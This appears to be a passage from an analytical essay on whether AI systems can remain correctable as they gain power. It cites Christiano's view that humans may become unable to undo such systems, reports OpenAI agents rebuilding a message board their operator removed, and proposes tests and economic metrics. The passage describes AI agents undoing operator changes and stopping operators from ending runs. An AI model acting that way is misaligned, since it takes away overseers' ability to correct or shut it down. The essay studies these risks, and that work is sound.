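Christiano expected this test to eventually become impossible to pass. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, that once a collective system is much more powerful than humans, humans won't be able to undo the changes that created it. He said that almost everyone doing anything, by which he meant mostly machines, would oppose them.

How a system responds to correction also matters. When a company changes a feed's weights, the feed produces a new ranking and does nothing to restore the old one. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board soon after the company removed it. OpenAI points out that the model had been in training while an earlier board existed, so the agents may have been repeating something they had learned, and their aim was still to pass a test. Agents that acted to stop their operators from ending a run would be much stronger evidence of a system that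 people can't correct.

Researchers could test the claim about groundwork by comparing companies. If those with years of search logs or social media records built far more capable agents than those without, the older systems would look like a necessary step. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is evidence against this. Habits of deference are easier to study directly. An agency could plant errors in an agent's advice and see whether analysts who had spent years working from ranked lists caught fewer than new recruits did. The difference might be small, since people also readily trust much simpler aids.

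Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the number of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, the amount of money those systems spend without supervision, and their share of the economy. If these figures rose while wages fell as a share of national output, their argument would look much stronger. But the figures wouldn't show that search engines or surveillance had started the process, because a country could hand its work to machines without having had either.
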